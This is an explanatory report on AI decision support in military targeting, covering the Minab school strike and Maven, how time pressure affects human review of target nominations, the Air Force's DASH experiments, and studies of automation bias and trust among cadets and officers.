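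The report would warrant some caution even if it were published. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered the investigation into a strike by his own command. That is normal, and CNN describes the investigation as independent. But an analysis of the case in Just Security, based on interviews, found that signals from senior commanders can shape what an investigation covers and concludes.

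### Old data and missed checks

The public evidence is strongest on the data. The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. American databases listed the whole site as a Guard facility. According to Livingstone, satellite images that Amnesty International analysed show that a wall appeared between the school and the compound at some point from 2013 to 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and a label on Google Maps, as the Slovenian report *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo* points out.

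An American intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019 and wrote a note about it, but the system that stored the note was not connected to the main database that planners draw targets from. That database continued to list the site as a Guard facility.

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. But images that old would date from early 2019 and should have shown the school's painted walls and pitch. Either the images were older than reported, or the school was visible in them and nobody recognised it.

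Several people could still have caught the error before the strike. The Pentagon has specialists in civilian harm mitigation, who map the civilian surroundings of a target, estimate who is likely to be there and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Their review was optional but had become routine. Officials in the inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that none of these specialists had looked at the Minab site. Hegseth had cut their teams by about 90 per cent across the Pentagon and from ten people to one at Central Command, and commanders had decided to leave them out of the planning. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the school. A review would probably have helped, given that the information was on Google Maps, but these teams have to choose which of a thousand sites to examine.

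According to Straight Arrow News, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting systems carried warnings that some records on Iranian targets were out of date and needed review, and that senior commanders approved some of the strikes anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. American officials have neither confirmed nor denied this.

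### The part played by AI

Officials in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that one of several causes was over-reliance on the AI in Maven by some staff at Central Command, who expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. The misclassified site went into Maven along with many others and came out as a recommended target for the first day.

Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but added that users often understand a tool differently from how its contract describes it.

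After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. Palantir could therefore build something like the check that staff had expected, which Maven apparently lacked in February. Software can work as designed and still lack a function its users assume it has, so the missing check does not make Maven defective. The failure was in the staff's understanding, because nobody had made sure they knew what Maven did not check.

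This account does not fit easily with CNN's. If the records already carried warnings, these may have stayed in the older databases and never appeared on Maven's screens, where the people preparing or approving the list could have seen them. In that case, the people who connected the systems share the responsibility. Or commanders may have seen the warnings and gone ahead, in which case better software would have made little difference. Public reporting does not establish which happened, or whether the school's own record carried a warning at all.

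AI may also have mattered because of its speed. In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of that work into minutes, according to people involved in the review. The time pressure came from the administration, which demanded an overwhelming assault and so left less time to finalise targets. Maven helped the staff meet that demand. Without it, they might have had to strike fewer sites or ask for more time. However, the database had been wrong since at least 2019, and nobody corrected it in the years when there was no rush.

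The evidence supports the finding that some staff trusted the system to perform a check it did not perform, while other checks were missing or overridden. But no inquiry or major investigation has established that AI chose the school, or that the school would have survived if people had prepared the list by hand. The same bad record could have misled staff working without AI.

Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, both Democrats, went further in an October letter to the president, citing Minab as an example of AI misuse, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. They also cited a near miss in which the military prepared to intercept a ship it had misidentified, which they said could easily have led to war with China. They raised the possibility that the children of Minab died because of faulty advice from an AI chatbot and asked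 for information about this, but offered no evidence that it happened. This claim is different from what the officials told Bloomberg about Maven.

In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the building was a military target. In their view, the failure "went beyond negligence". "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The finding does not depend on any role AI may have played. A White House spokeswoman, Anna Kelly, replied that Iran was the only party to the conflict that had committed war crimes.

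### The September hearing

On 16 September 2026, shortly before Bloomberg's account of the inquiry appeared, witnesses at a congressional hearing argued that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI supports. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the US House of Representatives, held the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported the witnesses' concern that targeting may outpace people's ability to confirm that the software's output is correct.

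The Pentagon has publicly answered this kind of criticism with its June assurance about a human in the loop. On Minab, its spokesperson said only that the incident was under investigation.

The witnesses and the Pentagon could both be right. If CNN's sources are correct, senior commanders approved the strikes on the first day's list, so people were in the loop when the missiles hit the school. Their approval did not protect the people inside because it relied on a record that no one had checked.

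### The missing figures

Neither military publishes how long its officers spend on a nomination, how many nominations they reject, or how often the ones they approve turn out to be wrong. Without those figures, the two wars can show that certain failures are possible, but not how common they are or whether AI makes them more or less likely.

The number of targets that staff reject matters most for judging human control. Suppose that Central Command's staff approved 1,000 targets on the first day. If they considered 1,300 and rejected 300, somebody was reading the files and felt free to refuse. If they rejected only two out of 1,002, the review was probably a formality, unless the list was unusually good. Of these figures, the Pentagon has released only the number of strikes, which would be the same in both cases.

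Calculating an error rate requires a count of all mistakes, but the public learns mainly of the worst ones. The Minab strike drew the attention of reporters, satellite analysts and the United Nations because the building housed a school full of children. A mistaken strike on an empty warehouse might never be reported. Dividing the known disasters by the total number of strikes would therefore understate the error rate by an unknown amount.

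There is also no comparison with targeting before AI. In August 2021, years before the Pentagon made Maven a cornerstone of its operations, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification. Finding out whether a staff with Maven makes more or fewer such errors per thousand strikes would require records from both periods and a consistent way of counting mistakes.

In the meantime, the public depends on people with a stake in how events are explained. Commanders might prefer to blame old data or software, and Palantir has contracts to protect. Officials who opposed the cuts to civilian protection have reason to stress those cuts. They may all be telling the truth about the part they saw. Members of Congress could ask for the figures in private, but their access has been poor during this war. The Pentagon refused a request from Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat,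 to visit the base in Qatar where Central Command has a headquarters, according to 72news.ru. It also refused a request from Joni Ernst, a Republican, to visit bases.

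## What does time pressure do to human checking?

A headquarters can only check as many nominations as its staff have time for. If r nominations arrive each hour and each needs t hours of review, the headquarters needs at least r × t reviewers. At 100 nominations an hour and 12 minutes (a fifth of an hour) each, that comes to 20 people on duty, or 60 to cover three eight-hour shifts. In practice it would need more, because nominations arrive in bursts and people take breaks.

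Suppose the headquarters has only 15 reviewers on duty. They can check 75 nominations an hour, so the backlog grows by 25 every hour. After an eight-hour shift it reaches 200, and a new nomination will wait 2 hours and 40 minutes for review. A warehouse will still be there after that wait, but a rocket launcher on a truck may have moved.

The head of the cell can accept the backlog, drop a quarter of the nominations unread, or cut each review from 12 minutes to nine. Shortening reviews is the easiest option because it can happen without anyone deciding on it. Each reviewer works a little faster, and the approvals on file look the same as before.

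A cell can also divide its time unevenly. The 15 reviewers have 900 minutes between them each hour, so they could give 80 straightforward nominations five minutes each and 20 doubtful ones 25 minutes each. This is sensible if they pick the right 20. But if they use the software's confidence score to choose, they will spend only five minutes on confident errors such as the potato store in the earlier example, which scored 91 per cent.

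### Applying this to the published figures

At Maven's reported capacity of 1,000 recommendations an hour, a team of 20 would have 1.2 staff-minutes for each, the 72 seconds cited earlier. If the same team had to review the 1,000 targets reported for the first 24 hours of the war with Iran over that whole period, it would have 28.8 staff-minutes per target.

These figures come from different settings. The team of 20 worked in Army exercises, while the 1,000 targets were on a Central Command list, and it is unclear how many people worked on it. Also, recommending a target does not mean it was struck.

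Both results are upper limits for a team of 20 that does all its reviewing within the period. The 28.8-minute figure assumes that everyone reviews targets for 24 hours without a break. With 12-hour shifts and ten people on duty at a time, it falls to 14.4 minutes, and if two people check each target separately, each check can last only 7.2 minutes. However, a staff that prepares its opening list weeks before a war could have much longer.

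The number of minutes spent on a review is only a rough guide to its quality, because some facts take much longer to check than others. A reviewer could have very quickly found the label on Google Maps for the school in Minab. Learning that a farm cooperative moves its potatoes at night might take a day of telephone calls.

### How errors get through

The number of wrong nominations that pass review is the number of nominations, multiplied by the share that are wrong, multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers miss:

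errors passed = nominations × error rate × (1 − share caught)

Suppose that 5 per cent of 1,000 nominations are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80 per cent of those 50 errors miss ten, while reviewers who catch half miss 25.

Now suppose that new software doubles the list to 2,000 nominations, 100 of them errors, and the staff stays the same size. If the reviewers still catch 80 per cent of the errors, 20 pass. But they now have half as long for each nomination, and if they therefore catch only 50 per cent, 50 pass. Mistaken approvals would then rise fivefold, from 10 to 50, when nominations had only doubled. These percentages are invented, and it is not known how steeply the share of errors caught falls as targeting reviews get shorter.

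More accurate software helps, but careless checking can cancel the gain. If the error rate in the original list of 1,000 falls to 2.5 per cent, 25 nominations are wrong, and reviewers who catch 80 per cent of them let five through. If reviewers come to rely on the better software and catch less than 60 per cent, more than ten errors get through, which is worse than before the improvement. This is a realistic worry because research cited by Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* shows that people pay less attention to monitoring a system as it becomes more reliable in routine use.

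Adding a second reviewer helps most if the two work independently. Two people who each catch half the errors would then together miss about a quarter, or 12 or 13 of the original 50. If both rely on the same misleading summary, they would still miss close to 25.

The formula leaves out good nominations that reviewers reject and real depots that the software never nominates. Either mistake can leave rockets in place to land on friendly positions, so a commander cannot simply tell the staff to refuse anything doubtful.

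### Doing the work and watching it

When software takes over the analysis, the reviewer also goes from doing the work to watching a program do it. Psychologists have found that people who monitor an automated system are often poor at taking over when it fails, which they call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. An officer whose approval the system must wait for is formally in the loop, but can still be out of it mentally.

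In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice in place of a human specialist, and measured how long people took to make decisions after it failed. Slower decisions were associated with low situation awareness. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while using the system.

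Lapses of attention might explain this, or a change in the feedback people get when a machine does the job. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had gone from actively working through the information to passively receiving it.

An analyst who builds a warehouse's target file by hand has to compare the images one by one, and may notice that the trucks come only at harvest time and wonder why. A reviewer who opens a finished file reads that the night-time movements are "consistent with resupply", and might not think of the harvest even after reading every word carefully.

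If passive reading is the main problem, giving the reviewer more time will only partly solve it. It might help more to have the reviewer do some of the analysis, for instance by deciding what the building is from the raw images before seeing the software's label. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored similar arrangements, in which a person and a computer shared a control task in various ways. In a busy headquarters, though, an independent judgment takes up some of the time the software was meant to save.

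One navigation task is a narrow basis for conclusions about targeting, but later research suggests a similar pattern. According to Richard and colleagues, a meta-analysis of earlier experiments (Onnasch et al., 2014) found that more automation improves routine performance and often lowers workload, but reduces situation awareness and makes people worse at recovering when the automation fails. Most shifts at a headquarters are routine, so the staff will see the benefits nearly every day and may go for months without seeing the drawbacks.

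Recovering from an automation failure may be harder in targeting than in tasks where the automation stops working. When a navigation aid goes blank, its user knows to take over. A targeting program that misidentifies a potato store as a depot keeps running normally, so the officer has to notice the error before correcting it.

### How many things one person can supervise

An officer can supervise only a limited number of automated tasks at once. Suppose each task needs two minutes of attention and can then run alone for eight. The officer can look after five tasks in a ten-minute cycle. If the officer needs an extra minute on each visit to work out what has happened since the last one, a visit takes three minutes and the cycle takes 11, so the officer can look after only three tasks. In general, the maximum number of tasks is the cycle length divided by the visit length, rounded down.

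Real supervisors probably do worse than this, because problems do not arrive one at a time. According to the studies that Richard and colleagues review, oversight gets worse when one person monitors several software agents, vehicles or robots under time pressure or in cluttered conditions. The time available to intervene is consistently one of the strongest predictors of how well people take over, and often matters more than experience. Better training for headquarters officers may therefore not make up for a shortage of time.

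Richard and colleagues also describe a hypothetical system that keeps reassigning tasks as the condition of military units changes. The number of items each officer must watch depends on how fast the system produces them, not on the size of the staff. Officers therefore have the least time to intervene when the fighting is most intense. The same problem would arise wherever a system's output can increase but the number of officers cannot.

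On-screen explanations can improve situation awareness, but they take time to read. If an officer receives 100 nominations an hour, each with an explanation that takes 15 seconds to read, reading them all takes 25 minutes of that hour. Richard and colleagues note that some attempts at transparency have increased the mental demands on users.

### The argument that AI buys time

A main argument for these systems is that they relieve time pressure. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, writes that supporters expect faster decisions, better situation awareness and less mental strain on decision-makers. He quotes Kathleen Hicks, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense, who expected AI to speed up commanders' decisions and "improve the quality and accuracy of those decisions". Drinkall himself worries that people understand the risks poorly.

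In the opinion essay *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, published by the National Defense University, Annett (2026) argues that events across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace already move too fast for people to follow unaided. If that is right, officers in a headquarters without AI would still be unable to deliberate calmly, because they would be tired and have more reports than they could read.

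Annett recommends designing command so that people can exercise authority "at machine speed". This is possible for some kinds of authority, since a commander can set limits in advance and software can apply them instantly, but nobody can read a target file that fast. She partly allows for this by proposing to keep people in the loop for decisions that are hard to reverse and on the loop where tempo matters more.

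The claim that AI can give people more time is easiest to assess with numbers. A hypothetical cell of 20 people, each working eight hours, has 160 staff-hours a day. By hand, each nomination takes three and a half hours to prepare and half an hour to review, so the cell completes 40 a day. Software then cuts the preparation to half an hour.

If the cell still produces 40 nominations, preparation takes only 20 staff-hours. That leaves 140 hours for review, or three and a half hours for each nomination instead of 30 minutes. This would be the large improvement that supporters of the technology have in mind.

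But the cell could also keep the half-hour review and produce 160 nominations a day. If 5 per cent of them are wrong and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors, the number they miss would rise from 0.4 a day to 1.6, even though they were just as careful as before. Or the headquarters could keep the output at 40 a day and cut the cell to five people, who would still have half an hour for each nomination. The software saves the same amount of work in all three cases.

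### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested such tools in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Each sprint lasts about two weeks and brings software developers together with battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. The first took place in Las Vegas in April 2025, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. The Air Force said the tools made staff decisions seven times faster, as Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reported.

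DASH 2, held that summer, dealt with choosing a weapon system to destroy an already identified target. Six companies and one military team watched crews do this by hand and then built tools to help them. In the final trials, crews with the tools competed against crews without them. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as the unaided crews, and was about as accurate as people.

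Major General Robert Claude, who took part, gave a more cautious account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He recalled that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the crews produced three in 16 minutes. The official account gives a much larger difference in the number of options, so he may have been describing a different tool or trial. Not all of the software's options would have worked. Some tools, for example, could propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Claude concluded that a person would still have to check the options for the foreseeable future.

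His figures suggest that crews had time to check all ten options. A crew that spent the nearly 16 minutes it saved on checking would have had more than a minute and a half for each option, and would still have finished no later than a crew working by hand. In that time, a battle manager might well notice that an option called for an infrared weapon under a cloudy sky.

Checking looks much harder at the top of the reported range. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need more than 16 hours. In practice the officer would look at the first few of the roughly 300 solutions to each problem and depend on the software to put the good ones first. According to an Air Force statement quoted by DefenseScoop, only about 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, though a single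 fix would have raised that above 90 per cent.

DASH 3, in September 2025, produced the strongest result in favour of the software. American, Canadian and British crews had to plan responses to problems such as protecting a disabled ship. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, people took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans met the same standard.

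The comparison put the human crews at a disadvantage. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately put the crews under stress and outside their usual training (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026). The crews mostly knew air operations, and one member had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They worked from about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents. The software received the same documents, but the company behind the best tool had standardised the data and translated the written guidance for it beforehand. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that devising courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

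Even so, the staff of a real headquarters in a crisis may also be tired, inexperienced and short of time. If the results apply there, a commander would be right to prefer the software's first draft to the staff's.

If each reported time refers to a single plan, a crew produces about three plans an hour, of which one or two are unsound. Software that produces a plan a minute and is right 97 per cent of the time also produces one or two unsound plans an hour, but the reviewer has to find them among 60 plans instead of three.

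None of this measures how well people check the software's work. In DASH 2, Air Force researchers collected data on the crews' performance and workload, but the official announcement doesn't give figures for how many unsound recommendations the crews caught or how long they spent checking. The best-known comparison from DASH 3 compares the software's plans with people's plans, and doesn't show how sound the software's plans were after people had reviewed them.

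A larger experiment in May 2026, called MASH, connected tools for three successive steps: deciding what can be done about a target, choosing the means, and building a plan around them. *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, by Henley, quotes Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, who said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and completed five or six with the tool. Some of that gain could be due to the week of practice. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reported that analysis of the data was still under way.

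At six taskings an hour, the team had about ten minutes for each. If it had done only one, it would have had about 50 minutes left to question the result. The experiment was about speed, so the team unsurprisingly did more taskings, and it may have checked them well.

### What decides where the saved time goes

People involved in the DASH series have described both uses of the time. Ohlund said after DASH 2 that the volume of output would let commanders "execute multiple kill chains simultaneously", which means more strikes at once. Captain Dennis Williams, a Canadian who took part in DASH 3, hoped that AI would free people to concentrate on the human side of warfare. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reported a further sprint in September 2026, after which the laboratory's lead, Elizabeth Frost, said a well-designed team of people and machines could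 "free up an operator's cognitive resources". Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no figures for how much of those resources was freed or what the operators did with them.

Whether staff use the time they save for checking probably depends most on who sets the number of targets. If a commander wants 40 particular depots destroyed, the staff can spend any time they save on checking those 40. But if the commander wants as many targets as the staff can find, they save no time, because another file follows each one they finish. Central Command's staff were reportedly in a similar position before the attack on Iran.

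A staff normally starts with the targets it is surest about. If software lets it go from 40 nominations a day to 160, many of the additional 120 will rest on weaker evidence, so the error rate may rise along with the volume.

Sometimes the target limits how long people have to decide. If a launcher will leave in ten minutes, a quicker analysis gives the officer and the lawyer more of those ten minutes to think. The argument that AI gives people more time is most persuasive in such cases, because they cannot get the time any other way. It is less persuasive for a warehouse that has stood in the same place for years.

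Time pressure also depends on staffing. If a headquarters cuts its reviewers as soon as the software arrives, those who remain don't get the time it saved to check nominations more carefully. The headquarters may save money, but it will have no spare reviewers when the number of nominations suddenly rises.

A commander can protect time for checking by setting it aside before the work begins. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that AI recommendations are hard to verify independently under time pressure. They want the Pentagon to require careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. They do not say how long a review should take, but any minimum would also limit the rate of approval. With 20 reviewers and 12 minutes per target, a headquarters can approve no more than 100 targets an hour, however many the software produces. To approve more, a commander would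 have to find more reviewers or openly order a shorter review.

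## Do soldiers trust AI advice too much or too little?

A reviewer with 12 minutes for a target still has to decide how much to trust the software, and people have made fatal mistakes by trusting automated systems too little or too much. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting a correct identification from the ship's own combat system, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). In 2003 a practice of defaulting to automatic settings contributed to deadly accidents with the Patriot missile, according to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023).

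The right amount of trust depends on how good the software is and how good the officer would be without it. Suppose an officer has to label 100 vehicles as friendly or hostile and would get 80 right unaided, while the software gets 95 right. An officer who ignores the software makes 20 mistakes, and one who always defers to it makes five. But if the software is right only half the time, always deferring leads to 50 mistakes. Knowing how often soldiers follow advice is therefore of little use without knowing how often the advice was right.

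### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, which trains future US Army officers. The cadets came from an international relations course required of all cadets, and earned a little course credit for taking part. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from an earlier survey in nine countries, all aged 25 or younger with some university education.

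Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary. They had a guide to the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they did ten real rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft and some of its features were obscured.

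In eight of the nine conditions, participants received a recommendation after each answer, from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or as still in testing. They randomly varied the type of adviser, its description and whether the advice was right. In the ninth condition, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

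The main results cover AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated rate of following wrong advice, in rounds with wrong advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

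The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could make this mistake. About half the advice was wrong. The cadets made the mistake in 20 of roughly 258 rounds with wrong advice (about 8 per cent), and the public in 143 of roughly 796 (about 18 per cent). The last row is a better guide to how often people follow wrong advice when they receive it. It comes from a regression on 870 rounds with wrong advice, which adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 for the public, do not overlap.

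These figures may understate the cadets' advantage. There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice could mislead only people who had started with the right one. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the public. So they probably had more chances to switch away from a correct answer, yet they did so less often.

### Did they reject good advice?

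Kahn and colleagues use the term "algorithm aversion" for the failure to switch after correct advice. They conclude that both groups were more prone to this than to automation bias, and that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not help them accept good advice. The counts are weak evidence for either conclusion.

Counting a kept answer as rejected advice is a problem because people also keep their answer when the adviser agrees with them. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice. The table has 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who correctly answered "friendly" and then got the same answer from the algorithm would count as having rejected correct advice.

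This would explain the strange result that the cadets kept their answer in 229 of the roughly 258 rounds in which they received correct advice, or nearly 90 per cent. In most of those rounds, their first answer was probably already right. If they did as well in these rounds as in practice, they needed the correct advice in only about 59 rounds and took it in 29, or about half. By the same calculation, the public needed it in about 380 rounds and took it in 78, or a fifth. These are rough guesses, since the practice rounds had no time limit. But the two groups could differ greatly in how well they used good advice, despite their nearly identical rates of 44.4 and 45.1 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

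Rejecting the advice may not have been a mistake. The adviser was right half the time on questions with two possible answers, which is no better than tossing a coin. Participants could not discover this because they received feedback only in the practice rounds, but ignoring the adviser completely would have been a good policy. The experiment is therefore much more informative about resistance to bad advice than about willingness to use good advice.

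### What the cadets paid attention to

The cadets switched more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6 per cent). Their switching rates did not differ significantly between AI advisers (6.5 per cent) and human analysts (6.1 per cent). In the public sample, neither the testing nor the kind of adviser had a significant effect. The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as these, so the differences between conditions are more reliable than the rates themselves.

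It's sensible to give more weight to an adviser described as well tested if the description is accurate and the tests are relevant. In the experiment, the description didn't indicate how accurate an adviser was, because the researchers made both kinds wrong equally often. A headquarters could have a similar problem without anyone lying. The developers of the program that flagged the potato store could truthfully say they had tested it extensively, even if they had done so only in a different kind of region. An officer with the cadets' habits would then trust it more than a program still in testing.

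### How far the result applies to a headquarters

The survey's respondents were cadets, not staff officers in combat. It took a median of 12 minutes, so it did not involve the prolonged workload discussed in the previous section. Each cadet also worked alone, whereas a captain in a headquarters who doubts a recommendation may have to say so in front of a colonel who has already accepted it.

The comparison with the public has its own weaknesses. The public answered in 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, and the cadets answered in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. That is reasonable for the task, but three years of seeing AI make mistakes could change how people treat its advice. The public sample also included people from eight countries besides the United States, so some of the difference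 may be due to nationality rather than military background.

Participants could check the advice in the rounds that produced the main result. The researchers left out the harder rounds, where the pictures completely hid one of the three features, because participants could not confirm by looking whether the advice was right. Many targeting decisions are more like those harder rounds. In the earlier example, the major could not have learned what was underneath the roof of the potato store by looking at it for longer.

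The experiment measured errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, but could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave no warning. This gap is significant because what officials have described in the Minab case is closer to an error of omission.

### Israeli personnel and strike decisions

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an Israeli study published online by the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, came closer to the work of a targeting cell by using a replica of a real military decision-support system. Its two experiments involved a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

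Yahli Shereshevsky, a legal scholar who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, summarised the results in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, but Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, calls the work "a single study with clear limitations".

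This is good evidence that soldiers do not always defer to a machine. It is less clear that the participants trusted the software too little, because their willingness to approve a strike does not show whether the strike was justified. If the software was less reliable than the intelligence officers, the participants were right to be more cautious with it.

The result also seems to conflict with the account of the Israeli officer who described spending 20 seconds on each Lavender target, but the different settings might explain this. He was working in a war, whereas people in an experiment have little reason to hurry and may be more careful than usual because researchers are watching.

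### What senior officers say they trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and the American military draws its generals and admirals from this group. The officers read descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war and rated how much they trusted it. Nine features varied at random across the descriptions, including the technology's precision and purpose, the number of civilian deaths, and who regulated the technology.

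On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral, the officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Average trust was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. It fell to 0.47 at the highest number of civilian deaths. The officers trusted AI more for intelligence collection than for strikes, and more under American or international regulation than under none. Whether an adversary had adopted the same technology made no clear difference.

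These officers seem to have thought about when AI deserves trust, and they did not simply defer to it. But they knew from the survey how precise the system was and how many civilians had died, which a reviewer usually doesn't know. An officer looking at a nomination has to decide before the strike and may have only a confidence score. Lushenko measured attitudes towards adopting a technology, which may not predict what the same officers would do with a particular recommendation. He notes that his survey did not reproduce the stress and lack of sleep of a crisis.

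### A little knowledge of AI

The public sample in the West Point study came from Horowitz and Kahn's survey of 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. All of them did the same aircraft task. The researchers combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index, then measured how often people changed their answer after AI advice.

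People with the least background in AI switched 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among those with somewhat more, then fell to 16 per cent among those at the top of the index. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this view, complete beginners are wary of AI, people with some background trust it too readily, and experts know when to check it.

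Switching isn't necessarily an error, however, because half the advice was right. A switching rate of 16 per cent could reflect good judgment or stubbornness. There is some evidence for good judgment. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more background in AI used its advice more accurately, with the accuracy rate rising from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent. But the estimate for those with the most background is based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's knowledge questions fully correctly.

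Skill at the task mattered too. After AI advice, people who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time, while those who got every round right switched 18 per cent of the time. This is desirable, since people who are good at identifying aircraft need less help.

### Accurate systems and persuasive explanations

People watch a reliable system less closely, as the previous section noted, and whether its accuracy varies may also matter. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, published in a medical informatics journal, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with systems that were consistently very accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. People may therefore stay alert mainly because they keep seeing the system fail. If a targeting program went wrong only at harvest time, its users would see no failures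 for most of the year and might have stopped checking by the time the harvest came.

Explanations can improve or worsen how people judge AI advice. In the Israeli experiments, more information about a recommendation removed participants' reluctance to rely on the software and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluation. But a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs encouraged users to examine the output critically and verify it independently.

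For the potato store, an explanation might show three confirmed depots with similar truck movements. This would be true and convincing, and the major would be more likely to approve the strike. If the screen showed that the program had never been given data from a farming district at harvest time, she would have a reason to call someone. Both explanations make the software more transparent, but only the second helps her find the mistake. A study that measures only whether explanations increase acceptance would count the depot explanation as a success.

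### Training as a remedy

Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers and a former Pentagon official, told Defense One that the West Point study suggests training could reduce automation bias (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026). He added that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove that training caused the cadets to do better than the public. The experiment did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones, or test the same cadets before and after a course. West Point selects its students and teaches them about military technology and decisions with serious consequences as well as AI, and any of this could explain the difference. The cadets scored nearly twice as high as the public on knowledge of AI, but in the regression neither a person's background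 in AI nor their practice score significantly predicted whether they followed wrong advice.

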